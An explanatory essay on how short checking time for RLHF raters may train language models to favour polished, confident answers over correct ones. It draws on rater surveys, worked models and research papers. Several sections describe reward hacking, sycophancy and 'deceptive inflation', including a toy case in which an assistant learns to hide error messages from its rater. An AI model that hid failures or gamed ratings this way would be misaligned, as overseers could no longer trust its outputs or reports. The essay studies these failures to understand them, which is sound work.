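# How limited evaluator time pushes trained models toward looking good over being good

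## How human ratings train a model, and how long raters get

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings to train a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to be helpful or correct. They then collect people's ratings of its answers, learn a reward from those ratings, and train the model to produce answers that score well under it. An early application to language models was OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant technique for fitting language models to human goals. Many of the raters are contractors with a few minutes to judge work that would take far longer to check. If they judge an answer by how it looks, training may produce models whose answers look right more often than they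 are.

A rater might have three minutes to compare two answers to a question about how much notice a buyer must give to end a 30-page supply contract. One answer gives the correct notice period in two plain sentences. The other is wrong because it misses an amendment on page 26 that changed the period, but it has headings, cites clause numbers and sounds confident. A contract of that length has about 12,000 words and takes about fifty minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The rater skims both answers, searches the contract for "notice", finds the original clause, which agrees with the wrong answer, and picks the wrong answer.

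The rating is meant to measure the answer's substance, which here is whether it gets the notice period right. The headings, length and confident tone are surface cues, features visible at a glance that may or may not accompany substance. Surface persuasiveness is the power of these cues to raise a rating while the substance stays the same. Checking time is the time the rater has left to test the substance after reading the answers, here perhaps a minute.

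### From a click to a trained model

Coyne describes the simplest version of the pipeline in four steps. Raters rank several outputs for the same prompt. Developers combine the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. They use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output, including ones no person has seen. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so it produces higher-scoring outputs. At that stage researchers call the language model the policy, meaning the thing that chooses what to output.

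Turning clicks into scores takes a statistical model, and the usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the chance is one half. Rearranging the formula shows that the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. In an invented example, 100 hurried raters see the contract question and 70 choose the polished wrong answer. The odds are 70 to 30, so the wrong answer scores higher than the right one by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Another 100 raters each get an afternoon to compare the same two answers, and 80 choose the correct one. The correct answer then scores higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

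A real reward model does this for many prompts at once. It is typically a language model that outputs a single number, and developers tune it until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. Since it has to score new answers, it relies on features that recur across the comparisons. If raters tended to pick long answers with headings, such answers will score well, and the data doesn't record whether any rater opened the contract.

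Optimising the policy against these scores can exaggerate the preferences behind them. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the trained policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the model is initially equally likely to write either contract answer. With β = 1, it writes the wrong one 70% of the time after training, matching the raters' preference. With β = 0.25, the odds become (70/30)⁴, about 30 to 1, and it writes the wrong one 97% of the time. A moderate majority among raters can therefore turn into near-uniform behaviour in the model. A preference for the correct answer is amplified in the same way. With the unhurried raters' scores and β = 0.25, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the correct answer.

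Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons and omits the last two of Coyne's steps. Raters' choices still set the training target, so the model can learn any skew in them.

### Why random errors matter less than shared ones

Hurried raters will make mistakes, but mistakes alone don't produce a model that writes polished, wrong answers. Of the careful raters in the earlier example, 80% chose correctly. If half of the whole group got bored and clicked at random, the share choosing the correct answer would fall to 65% and the score gap would shrink from 1.39 to 0.62. The gap would still favor the correct answer, and with β = 0.25 the policy would write that answer 92% of the time. Errors like these are noise because they cancel on average, and developers can reduce much of it by collecting more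 ratings.

Directional bias differs from random error because it favours the same features every time. If raters tend to prefer confident answers whenever they can't check them, collecting ten times as many ratings will only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies described either choosing at random, which adds noise, or deliberately picking the worst output. Picking the worst output adds a bias against quality, though not one toward polish, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

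Combining several raters' votes doesn't necessarily help. Coyne notes that a yes-or-no verdict may be defensible for factual questions because of Condorcet's result that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter. This holds only if each voter is right more often than not. In the hurried contract case, each rater is right 30% of the time, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. A majority verdict also discards the 30 dissenting votes, which were the only sign of trouble.

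Developers can check ratings by measuring how often raters agree with one another, or by comparing the ratings with gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on which answer is correct. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because seventy people misled by the same headings will still agree. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about human evaluation generally, noting that raters can agree because they converge on surface cues only loosely related to quality. Gold labels can expose the problem if the people who wrote them read the whole document.

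Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the measured reward but fails to raise, or even lowers, the quality that the reward stands for. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, and in the hurried version of the example the wrong answer scores higher.

### The argument in four links

The claim that short checking time pushes models toward looking good consists of four linked claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

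1. Raters with less time check less. This fails if they would have left the extra minutes unused anyway.
2. Raters who check less put more weight on surface cues. This fails if haste only makes them erratic, which would add noise and no bias.
3. The reward model learns that weighting from their ratings. This fails if careful ratings outweigh the hurried ones, or if developers successfully correct for features such as length.
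4. Optimisation amplifies the weighting in the policy's outputs. This fails if developers optimise only lightly, or if some other training signal, such as tests that generated code has to pass, pulls harder toward correctness.

A timer on a rating task therefore settles very little by itself. It does affect how far the argument applies to actual training, because the argument starts from raters having little time and is of limited interest if they have plenty.

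### What raters say about their time

The three minutes in the contract example come from Google's early chatbot work. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Bloomberg found that people rating Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes to respond. One of their tasks involved a user's question, an AI-generated response, and some AI-generated sentences with their sources. In its own training document, Google warned of almost the same problem as in the contract example, saying that the answers may often "misrepresent the information" or add things missing from the evidence.

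The fullest recent account of raters' time limits is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity released in September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. For 69% of respondents, the job required meeting an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of that group, and so more than a third of everyone surveyed, felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% said they at least occasionally skip or escalate a task because the time is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. If raters skip tasks they can't finish in time, the outputs that most need checking are the most likely to leave their queue.

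A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task and close monitoring of the time. Another recalled a meeting where the man in charge of Google's rating projects told staff, "You better get your times down or you won’t have a job". A worker at the vendor Telus said that someone who takes ten minutes over a five-minute task gets paid for five, even if the task is to review a video that could run for three hours. Reviewing videos for rule-breaking is content moderation, not the rating of chatbot answers, but a former worker on the rating platform Outlier described similar time pressure with text. The worker had to read, grade and write feedback on an essay-length piece in a project where the average turnaround was supposed to be five minutes. Some Outlier projects had a hard limit of an hour, after which the task expired and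 the worker earned nothing for it.

A lack of expertise can also stop a rater from checking an answer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe a change in Google's rating policy in late 2024. Raters had previously passed specialised material on if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it. Under the new policy, Google encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Another hour may do very little to help a rater who can't follow the technical argument in an answer.

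The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and one of the two organisations behind the survey is a union campaigning for better conditions, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Respondents' job titles also range from search quality rater to internet safety evaluator, so the 69% isn't an estimate for people whose ratings are used in RLHF. The workers' accounts are much stronger evidence that tight timers exist and that pay can depend on them, because workers at separate companies describe the same arrangement. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) gives a similar account of a firm he doesn't name. His tasks included reviewing generated output, and the software timed him and gave his work to somebody else if he ran over. He had come from a government job where accuracy came before deadlines, and he thought the timers created a "crazy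 reverse incentive". The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung lists average handling time among the most widely used metrics in data work.

Some raters work in blocks longer than five minutes. Nieman Lab describes a journalist whose rating work on Outlier mostly comes in 30-minute blocks, and who scores real chatbot conversations against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a company paying at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions that took about two hours each. But those experts were writing answers, and a company that pays for two hours of writing may allow far less time for judging.

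### What the firms say, and one measured case

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports on the roughly 1,400 raters whom the contractor GlobalLogic employs for Google. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google replied that the raters are employees of GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, which is responsible for their working conditions. Mercor, which supplies contractors for work on ChatGPT, told Cox that it hires its experts for their "expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it catches using AI for the work. Neither Google's statement nor Mercor's confirms or denies time limits.

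*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal instruction guide for OpenAI's raters, which calls for responses that give "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Users presumably want all of that, and all of it counts towards an excellent response. But a rater can judge warmth in seconds, while accuracy may take an hour to check. There is also some evidence that raters are under pressure not to rush, despite the timers. Reviewers who check other contractors' work for OpenAI look for signs of AI use, including finishing very quickly.

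The best measurement of raters' time comes from an academic study, JudgmentBench. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written legal work such as analyses of court orders and drafts of contract clauses. They encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, or an hour on each task of three evaluations. The lawyers took far less time, with a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two outputs and 4.73 minutes to score one output against a rubric.

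Some of that speed comes from the study's design. Each task covered every pairing of three outputs, so by the second pair a lawyer had already seen most of the text. Even so, at the median pace, a lawyer would spend about six minutes in total on three pieces of legal work and any source documents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time partly by using rules of thumb, such as favouring the longer output. This complicates any simple version of the first link. The time limit was ten times what a typical comparison took, so raising it to 40 minutes would probably have changed little. The limit on checking may be how long raters choose to spend, which the timer only partly influences.

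### How much of training still depends on human ratings

Human ratings are now one of several sources of reward. Software can check a maths problem with a known answer, or run a program against a set of tests, without a rater. For other tasks, developers can use another AI model to grade the output, often against a rubric. Yang and colleagues describe preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback for training in areas where answers can't be checked automatically. A rater's checking time also matters most in these areas.

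The laboratories confirm that they use a mixture but don't give its proportions. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, a long written statement of how its models should behave, plays "a crucial role in our training process". It confirmed to Cox in September 2026 that it also uses human review to improve its models. At OpenAI, hundreds of contractors on Project Lily read real users' prompts, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT responses. An internal document that Cox obtained later in September put the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand.

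Those headcounts show that human rating is still in substantial use, but they can't be converted into a share of training. No established public figure exists for that share, and the right unit for measuring it isn't obvious. A reward model fitted to one batch of ratings can score far more outputs than the raters read, so a small amount of human labour may steer a large amount of training. Ten thousand contractors could also spend most of their time on evaluation or writing examples, and contribute few of the comparisons that set the reward.

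Moving to AI graders also shifts human work to an earlier stage, writing the rubrics. Mercor's recruiting page for a *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* promises designers and other creative professionals that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". An expert can spend a day on a rubric that an AI grader then applies thousands of times, which is a far better use of scarce human attention than a three-minute rating. The grader still has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion, however, and Yang and colleagues cite research that found AI graders sensitive to the length of answers and the order in which they appear.

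## What theory predicts when checking time runs short

A rater who has no time to check an answer can reasonably favour a polished one. If careful answers usually look careful, judging by appearance is more accurate than guessing. This makes the second link in the argument, that less checking leads to more reliance on surface cues, plausible even without experimental evidence. A small model can show how large the effect might be and how training would respond to it. Its round numbers are illustrative and don't come from real raters.

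### A worked model of a hurried rater

Let *q* stand for an answer's substance, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 across many answers. The rater can't see *q* but has two clues to it. The first is the surface cue, *s* = *q* + *u*, where *u* is a random error with variance 1. Good answers tend to look good, but many look better or worse than they are. The second clue is what the rater finds by checking for *t* minutes, *y* = *q* + *e*, where *e* is an error with variance 10/*t*, so doubling the checking time halves the variance.

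The best estimate of *q* weights each clue by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{s + (t/10)\,y}{2 + t/10}$$

The 2 in the denominator is the cue's precision of 1 plus 1 for the rater's prior knowledge that answers average 0. The cue gets 10/*t* times as much weight as the findings. Cutting the time from 20 minutes to 2 raises the cue's weight from 0.25 to about 0.45 and lowers the findings' weight from 0.50 to about 0.09.

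Suppose a developer trains a policy on these estimates, and training can shift its outputs towards more polish or more substance. Call the size of each shift "effort". Each kind of effort carries a penalty equal to half its square, so each further improvement adds more penalty than the last. Training raises each kind of effort until the penalty for a little more equals the resulting gain in the rater's estimate, which happens when effort equals the rater's weight on that quality. The policy therefore puts twice as much effort into substance as into polish with 20-minute raters, but five times as much into polish as into substance with 2-minute raters.

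| Checking time | Effort on polish | Effort on substance (and rise in quality) | Rise in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 minutes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 minutes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 minutes | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Raters with 20 minutes underestimate how much the policy's quality has risen, while raters with less than five minutes overestimate it. A developer relying on the 2-minute ratings would think the model had improved more than twice as much as it had.

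These results depend heavily on the assumption that work on substance leaves the cue unchanged. That fits the contract example, where finding the amendment on page 26 corrects the notice period but doesn't change the headings or tone. It fits less well where understanding a problem also makes the explanation clearer. If every gain in substance showed up in full in the cue, the policy would put three times as much effort into substance as into polish at 20 minutes, and still 1.2 times as much at 2 minutes. Polish would never get more effort than substance, however short the time. Cutting the time from 20 minutes to 2 would shrink the gain in quality by about a quarter, compared with more than four fifths in the table. The size of the problem therefore depends a lot on how easily a policy can improve the cue without improving the substance.

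The table also assumes the third link, that the reward model reproduces the raters' estimates. A reward model that could detect only the cue would learn to score each answer at half its cue value, whether the raters had 2 minutes or 20. Careful raters put less direct weight on the cue, but their findings are correlated with it, and the two effects cancel exactly. Longer checking therefore helps only if the reward model can recognise what the checkers found.

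### What happens if the rater catches on

Before training, the 2-minute rater is right to use the cue, because ignoring it would raise the error variance of the estimate from 0.45 to 0.83. The cue starts to mislead the rater when training adds polish unconnected to quality, because the rater's weights were set when the two were correlated.

A rater who notices the added polish could mark every answer down by its average amount. This corrects the average rating but leaves the incentive to add polish unchanged. When the rater compares two answers, the same deduction applies to both and cancels, so extra polish still helps an answer win.

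Trusting the cue less works better. Suppose the added polish varies so much between answers that the variance of *u* rises from 1 to 4. The 2-minute rater's best weights are then about 0.17 on the cue and 0.14 on the findings. A rater who ignored the cue would put 0.17 on the findings and leave the policy no reason to polish, but that is only about a third of the 0.50 that substance received from a 20-minute rater. Scepticism can remove the bias towards polish, but the reward for being right stays weak because the rater didn't have time to collect enough information.

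All of this requires fresh ratings, because a reward model trained on the old ones will keep rewarding polish as much as it did before.

Hiring more hurried raters doesn't help much either. Suppose a hundred people each spend two minutes on the same answer and the developer averages their ratings. Each person finds something slightly different, so the errors in *y* mostly cancel, but everyone sees the same headings, so the error in *s* stays. The average still puts five times as much weight on the cue (0.45) as on substance (0.09). Averaging removes little because the findings account for only about a sixth of the random error in a single two-minute rating, and the shared cue accounts for the rest. This applies to averaging raters' verdicts, not to pooling what they found before anyone judges.

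### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists worked out the incentive half of this model decades ago, for human employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose jobs have several parts, some easier to measure than others. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure, and concentrate on the basic skills that the tests did measure. In the formal model, a worker puts effort into each task until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra pay it brings, the same rule that produced the table.

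Their main case predicts a sharper shift than the table shows. They assume that effort is interchangeable, so an hour spent on one task takes an hour from another and is equally hard for the worker. The worker then puts all their effort into whichever task pays better. With the weights from the worked model, the policy would put everything into substance when raters have more than ten minutes and everything into polish when they have less. Real training presumably falls somewhere between a smooth shift and a sudden flip, but the theory can't predict where.

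Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. They conclude that if the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. The flat fee works because people in the model will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and don't mind how they divide it between tasks.

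A developer can train a policy less hard on the rating, though it can't offer the policy a flat fee. Suppose the developer counts both kinds of effort in the worked model as downsides and can multiply the reward by any number. The best multiplier is 1.6 with 20-minute raters and 0.42 with 2-minute raters, so the hurried ratings justify training about a quarter as hard. This supports penalizing drift from the starting model, and penalizing it more when the ratings are worse.

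In most of the 1991 analysis, noisy measurement is costly because workers dislike unpredictable pay, a reason that doesn't apply to a policy. A footnote describes a closer case, in which the worker can manipulate the performance measure and the employer weakens the incentive to limit the effort the worker puts into manipulating it. Unlike noise, this kind of manipulation doesn't average out, and neither does polish.

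Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument directly to AI training. They split quality into dimensions and assume that any evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has. For each covered dimension they define a distortion index:

$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

Here *w* is how much the developer values the dimension, *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how much the model's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals the model has already absorbed. For a dimension that the evaluation misses, the index is 1 − λ, its lowest possible value.

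In an invented example, a developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and pleasing the user 0.2, while hurried raters reward them at 0.4 and 0.6. With λ at 0.8, accuracy gets an index of 0.6 and pleasing the user gets 2.6. The theory therefore predicts sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Wang and Huang also use sycophancy as an example and attribute it to raters who struggle to tell "correct but uncomfortable" from "incorrect but pleasing". They explain needlessly long answers the same way.

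The index is useful for ranking, but the paper is wrong that a covered dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. With a fixed budget of effort, whether a dimension gets too much also depends on the other dimensions. If three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 10, 1.1 and 0.5, the first can take nearly the whole budget and leave the second with less than it should have. The paper's central theorem proves that some distortion always occurs when evaluation is incomplete, but it sets no minimum size for that distortion, so a developer can't use it to work out whether two minutes of checking is much worse than twenty.

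They do argue that the problem should grow. A model that uses several tools can misuse each tool and can also combine any two of them badly. If one pair of tools in five interacts, 10 tools create at least 19 things to check and 40 tools create at least 196. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of things checked falls towards zero. In the worked model, this amounts to raising the 10 in 10/*t*. If outputs become five times as hard to check, 20 minutes of checking achieves only what 4 minutes did before, so raters with the same amount of time end up hurried.

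### Rewards that leave something out

The 2-minute rater still gives substance a little weight. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse rewards that give no weight to some of the things people care about. Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four attributes equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, which the paper models by capping the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

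The best possible outcome is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14. As the system optimises, the total first rises and then falls. A developer who checks early would see real improvement and might conclude that the reward works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest possible level, because it could trade any remaining amount for more of something the reward counts. Optimising any fixed, incomplete reward for long enough leaves people worse off than when they started if two further conditions hold. Pushing any attribute far enough must eventually remove more value than it adds, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. The loss has no limit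 if that attribute can keep falling.

This goes further than the worked model, where adding polish doesn't make substance harder to improve and substance never falls below its starting level. Hurried ratings would make substance decline if polish used up something that substance needs. For example, when an answer has a length limit, space used for a confident introduction isn't available for the caveat that makes the answer correct.

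The same paper also has a more hopeful result, which is that people can keep the system improving by revising the reward at regular intervals, provided the system doesn't move too fast between revisions or waste resources. At each revision, they reward the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This resembles how developers collect new ratings between rounds of training. However, the people in the model see the full state of the world at each revision, including attributes the reward omits, whereas raters with two minutes per answer would struggle to notice that something they don't check has got worse.

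### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF with a rater who compares two runs of an AI system but sees only part of each. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened in the hidden parts and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief, with the same kind of random error as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns how good each run looks and trains the policy to produce runs that look good. Even infinitely many comparisons wouldn't change this, because raters would still see only part of each run.

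They distinguish two ways for this to go wrong, using two kinds of error. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the reverse. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, for which their theorem uses one that is truly optimal:

- **Deceptive inflation** occurs when the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better overall.
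- **Overjustification** occurs when the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is truly worse overall.

Neither definition requires intent. In the worked model, training on 2-minute ratings produces deceptive inflation relative to the untrained policy, because ratings rise by 0.21 while quality rises by only 0.09.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because giving people more accurate information sounds harmless. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, leaving time to plan the next steps. The student instead spends the whole hour reporting, so the advisor is better informed about the work but the project suffers.

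By their theorem, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly optimal policy that isn't also the best-looking one. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference between them grows. Overestimation must therefore have increased, underestimation decreased, or both.

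Two toy examples show how the rater's beliefs determine which failure appears. In the first, an AI assistant installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the rater. If the log shows no errors or output, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped a step or hid a failure, and a rater who rarely suspects hiding will reward hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the assistant can add a long log that the rater would rather not read. A rater who distrusts a missing message teaches the assistant to produce the long log anyway, while one who trusts it too much teaches the assistant to skip the installation. In simulations that trained assistants on a simulated rater's choices, the behaviour switched where calculations predicted in the first example, and in all but four cases in the second.

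The second example complicates the advice to be sceptical, because distrust leads the assistant to spend effort proving that it did the work. In the worked model, distrust only weakened the cue. A chatbot might similarly stuff its answer with citations and displayed reasoning, which would leave a hurried rater even less time.

Lang and colleagues also find that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly. Apparent and true value are then equal on average, even if the rater sees nothing of the individual run. They call these conditions unrealistic, and they are especially unrealistic during training, when the policy keeps changing.

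The theory applies, though imperfectly, to a rater who is short of time. All 30 pages of the contract in the running example are on the rater's screen, but in the theory an unread page counts as hidden. The paper itself cites the growing time needed to evaluate AI behaviour as a reason for studying the problem. However, the theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same observation, while two people skimming the same contract may read different pages. More time would also fix the skimming problem, but it wouldn't reveal an error message that never reaches the log.

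### When worse reviewing attracts more work

So far we have treated checking time as fixed. In scientific peer review, it depends partly on how authors behave, and their behaviour depends on the quality of reviewing. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) study this feedback loop in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, using a model that the economists Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani built for grant competitions.

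An elite journal has room for a share *k* of all the papers a field produces. Paper quality follows the same bell curve as before. Each author has a rough private sense of how good their paper is, and a reviewer's score is another rough measure of the same thing. Submitting costs an author *c*, including the delay in publishing elsewhere, and acceptance brings a reward *v*. The journal accepts every paper that scores above a threshold. Rank authors from 0 to 1 by how good they think their papers are, and let *a*(*m*) be the chance of acceptance for the author at rank *m*. Two conditions then determine who submits:

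$$v\,a(\hat{m}) = c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_{\hat{m}}^{1} a(m)\,dm = k$$

The first condition describes the marginal author, at rank $\hat{m}$, whose expected net gain from submitting is zero. The authors who submit are those ranked higher. The second condition is that the accepted papers exactly fill the journal.

In Bergstrom and Gross's main example, the journal has room for 20% of papers, acceptance is worth five times what an author gives up to submit, and the author's and reviewer's errors in judging a paper both have a standard deviation of 1. An author who is indifferent between submitting and not submitting therefore has a 20% chance of acceptance. Solving the two conditions numerically shows that about 55% of authors submit. If the standard deviation of the reviewer's error doubles to 2, the share rises to about 65%, because noisier reviewing narrows the gap between strong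 and weak papers' chances of acceptance and leads more authors to submit.

The feedback loop appears once review noise depends on the number of submissions. When more papers arrive, editors have to give their best reviewers more work or turn to less suitable people. Either way, the reviews get less accurate. This attracts more papers, and the cycle repeats.

How much the loop adds depends on how quickly accuracy falls, which nobody has measured for this model. In one illustration, Bergstrom and Gross set the standard deviation of review noise to 0.25 plus the square root of the share of authors who submit. This rule gives almost exactly the 55% example as its starting point. If the reward for acceptance then doubles to ten times the cost, submissions rise to about 74% with review noise fixed at 1, and to about 77% with the loop. In this case, the loop makes the overload somewhat worse, but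 most of the increase comes from the bigger reward. Bergstrom and Gross note that the loop could in principle run until every author submits everything, but they think this is unlikely under reasonable settings.

*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) presents an earlier model of computer science conferences with a similar cycle, and tests whether getting more reviews for each paper helps. Going beyond three reviews rarely improved the outcome, while somewhat better reviews often improved it substantially. The model treats reviewers' errors as independent, which is the most favourable assumption for averaging. If reviewers were swayed by the same surface cues, extra reviews would help even less.

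Neither model deals directly with looking good. Reviews in the Bergstrom and Gross model are noisy but unbiased, so no feature of a paper earns it undeserved credit. Quality is also fixed from the start, and authors choose only whether to submit. They can't polish a paper. They also can't improve it, which Bergstrom and Gross call perhaps the most important simplification. The loop predicts more submissions and worse sorting, but no drift towards style.

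Adding a surface cue would produce that drift. The variance of review noise corresponds to 10/*t* in the worked model, so a standard deviation of 1 is equivalent to ten minutes of checking, and a standard deviation of 2 to two and a half minutes. A reviewer who also saw the worked model's cue would give it the same weight as the findings in the first case and four times as much weight as the findings in the second. An overloaded journal would then attract more papers and give researchers more reason to polish them.

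The loop applies less easily to RLHF because developers, rather than the policy, choose how many outputs to have rated. Developers also pay their raters, while peer-reviewed journals mostly don't pay reviewers. A similar loop could start if developers responded to unreliable ratings by collecting more of them from the same workforce. Each rater would then have less time per answer. The larger sample would average out some of the noise, but each rating would depend more on the cue.

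## Controlled experiments on hurried judges and on reviewers

In the worked model, a rater with less time gives the surface cue more weight. Real people might do the same, or might only make more random mistakes. An experiment can help tell these apart by giving randomly chosen people less time and measuring what sways their judgements.

### Two routes to persuasion

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways people decide whether to accept a message. In systematic processing, they work through the arguments. In heuristic processing, they use simple rules, such as trusting experts or agreeing with people they like. These rules take less effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to use them when little depended on getting the answer right.

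To test this, Chaiken had students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. The administrator gave either six arguments or two, and had either praised or insulted undergraduates earlier in the interview. Among students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, six arguments were more persuasive than two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likable administrator, and the number of arguments made no significant difference.

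Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out a flaw in this design that also matters for rating chatbot answers. A reader can see that a message makes many points without following any of them, so the number of arguments can itself be a surface cue. The students who seemed to be thinking harder may just have been using a different shortcut.

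Their own experiment kept the length constant and varied the quality of the arguments. They played 145 students a recording that proposed a compulsory exam for final-year students. The strong version cited statistics, while the weak one relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who took a similar exam and now had a prestigious job. Half the students were told that the recording was based on a report by a high-school class, and half that the report came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Half were also told that the exam could be introduced the following year, and the rest that it would take ten years. Argument quality had a stronger effect on students who might have to take the exam, and the source's expertise had a stronger effect on the others. The expertise result only just reached statistical significance.

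Petty and Cacioppo called these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion. Both experiments varied how much people cared, not how much time they had. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain that systematic processing requires both the motivation and the ability to think carefully, and that ability includes having enough knowledge and time. Shortcuts depend much less on either motivation or ability. The theory therefore predicts that raters will rely on surface cues if they are rushed, don't care, or don't understand the subject. Longer time limits directly fix only the rushing.

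Attempts to replicate this kind of result have had mixed success. One well-known study reported that people respond more to the quality of arguments if they score high on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, covers a repeat of the study with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments again persuaded people more than weak ones, but the expected difference between high and low scorers didn't reliably appear. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports another attempt, with a revised procedure and 1,219 participants at nine sites. The difference appeared but was much smaller than in the original study, accounting for about 2.4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

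Other psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single process in which people treat both cues and arguments as evidence. The worked model also has only one route, since its rater combines the cue and the findings by a single rule, and it still predicts more reliance on the cue when time is short. The argument therefore doesn't depend on which account is right, as long as the weights shift toward the cue, as both accounts suggest.

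### Judging headlines in a few seconds

The best-known experiments on hurried judgements of truth use news headlines. In the main study of *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), 1,012 online participants judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate. About 600 of them judged each headline twice. For the first answer they had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pilot, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while they decided. They then saw the headline again and answered without the deadline or the dots. The other participants judged each headline once, without any limits.

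With time to think, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The ratio of the odds of accepting a true headline to the odds of accepting a false one rose by about 43% between the first answer and the second. In a separate test of politically neutral headlines with 623 people, this ratio rose by about 60%. The hurried answers were also worse by a similar amount when Bago and colleagues compared them with those of people who answered only once, so the improvement probably didn't come just from seeing the headlines a second time.

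If an AI rater behaved the same way, haste would raise its false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts as right, without making it reject many more correct ones. The rater would be biased toward accepting outputs in general, which doesn't by itself favour a polished answer over a plain one.

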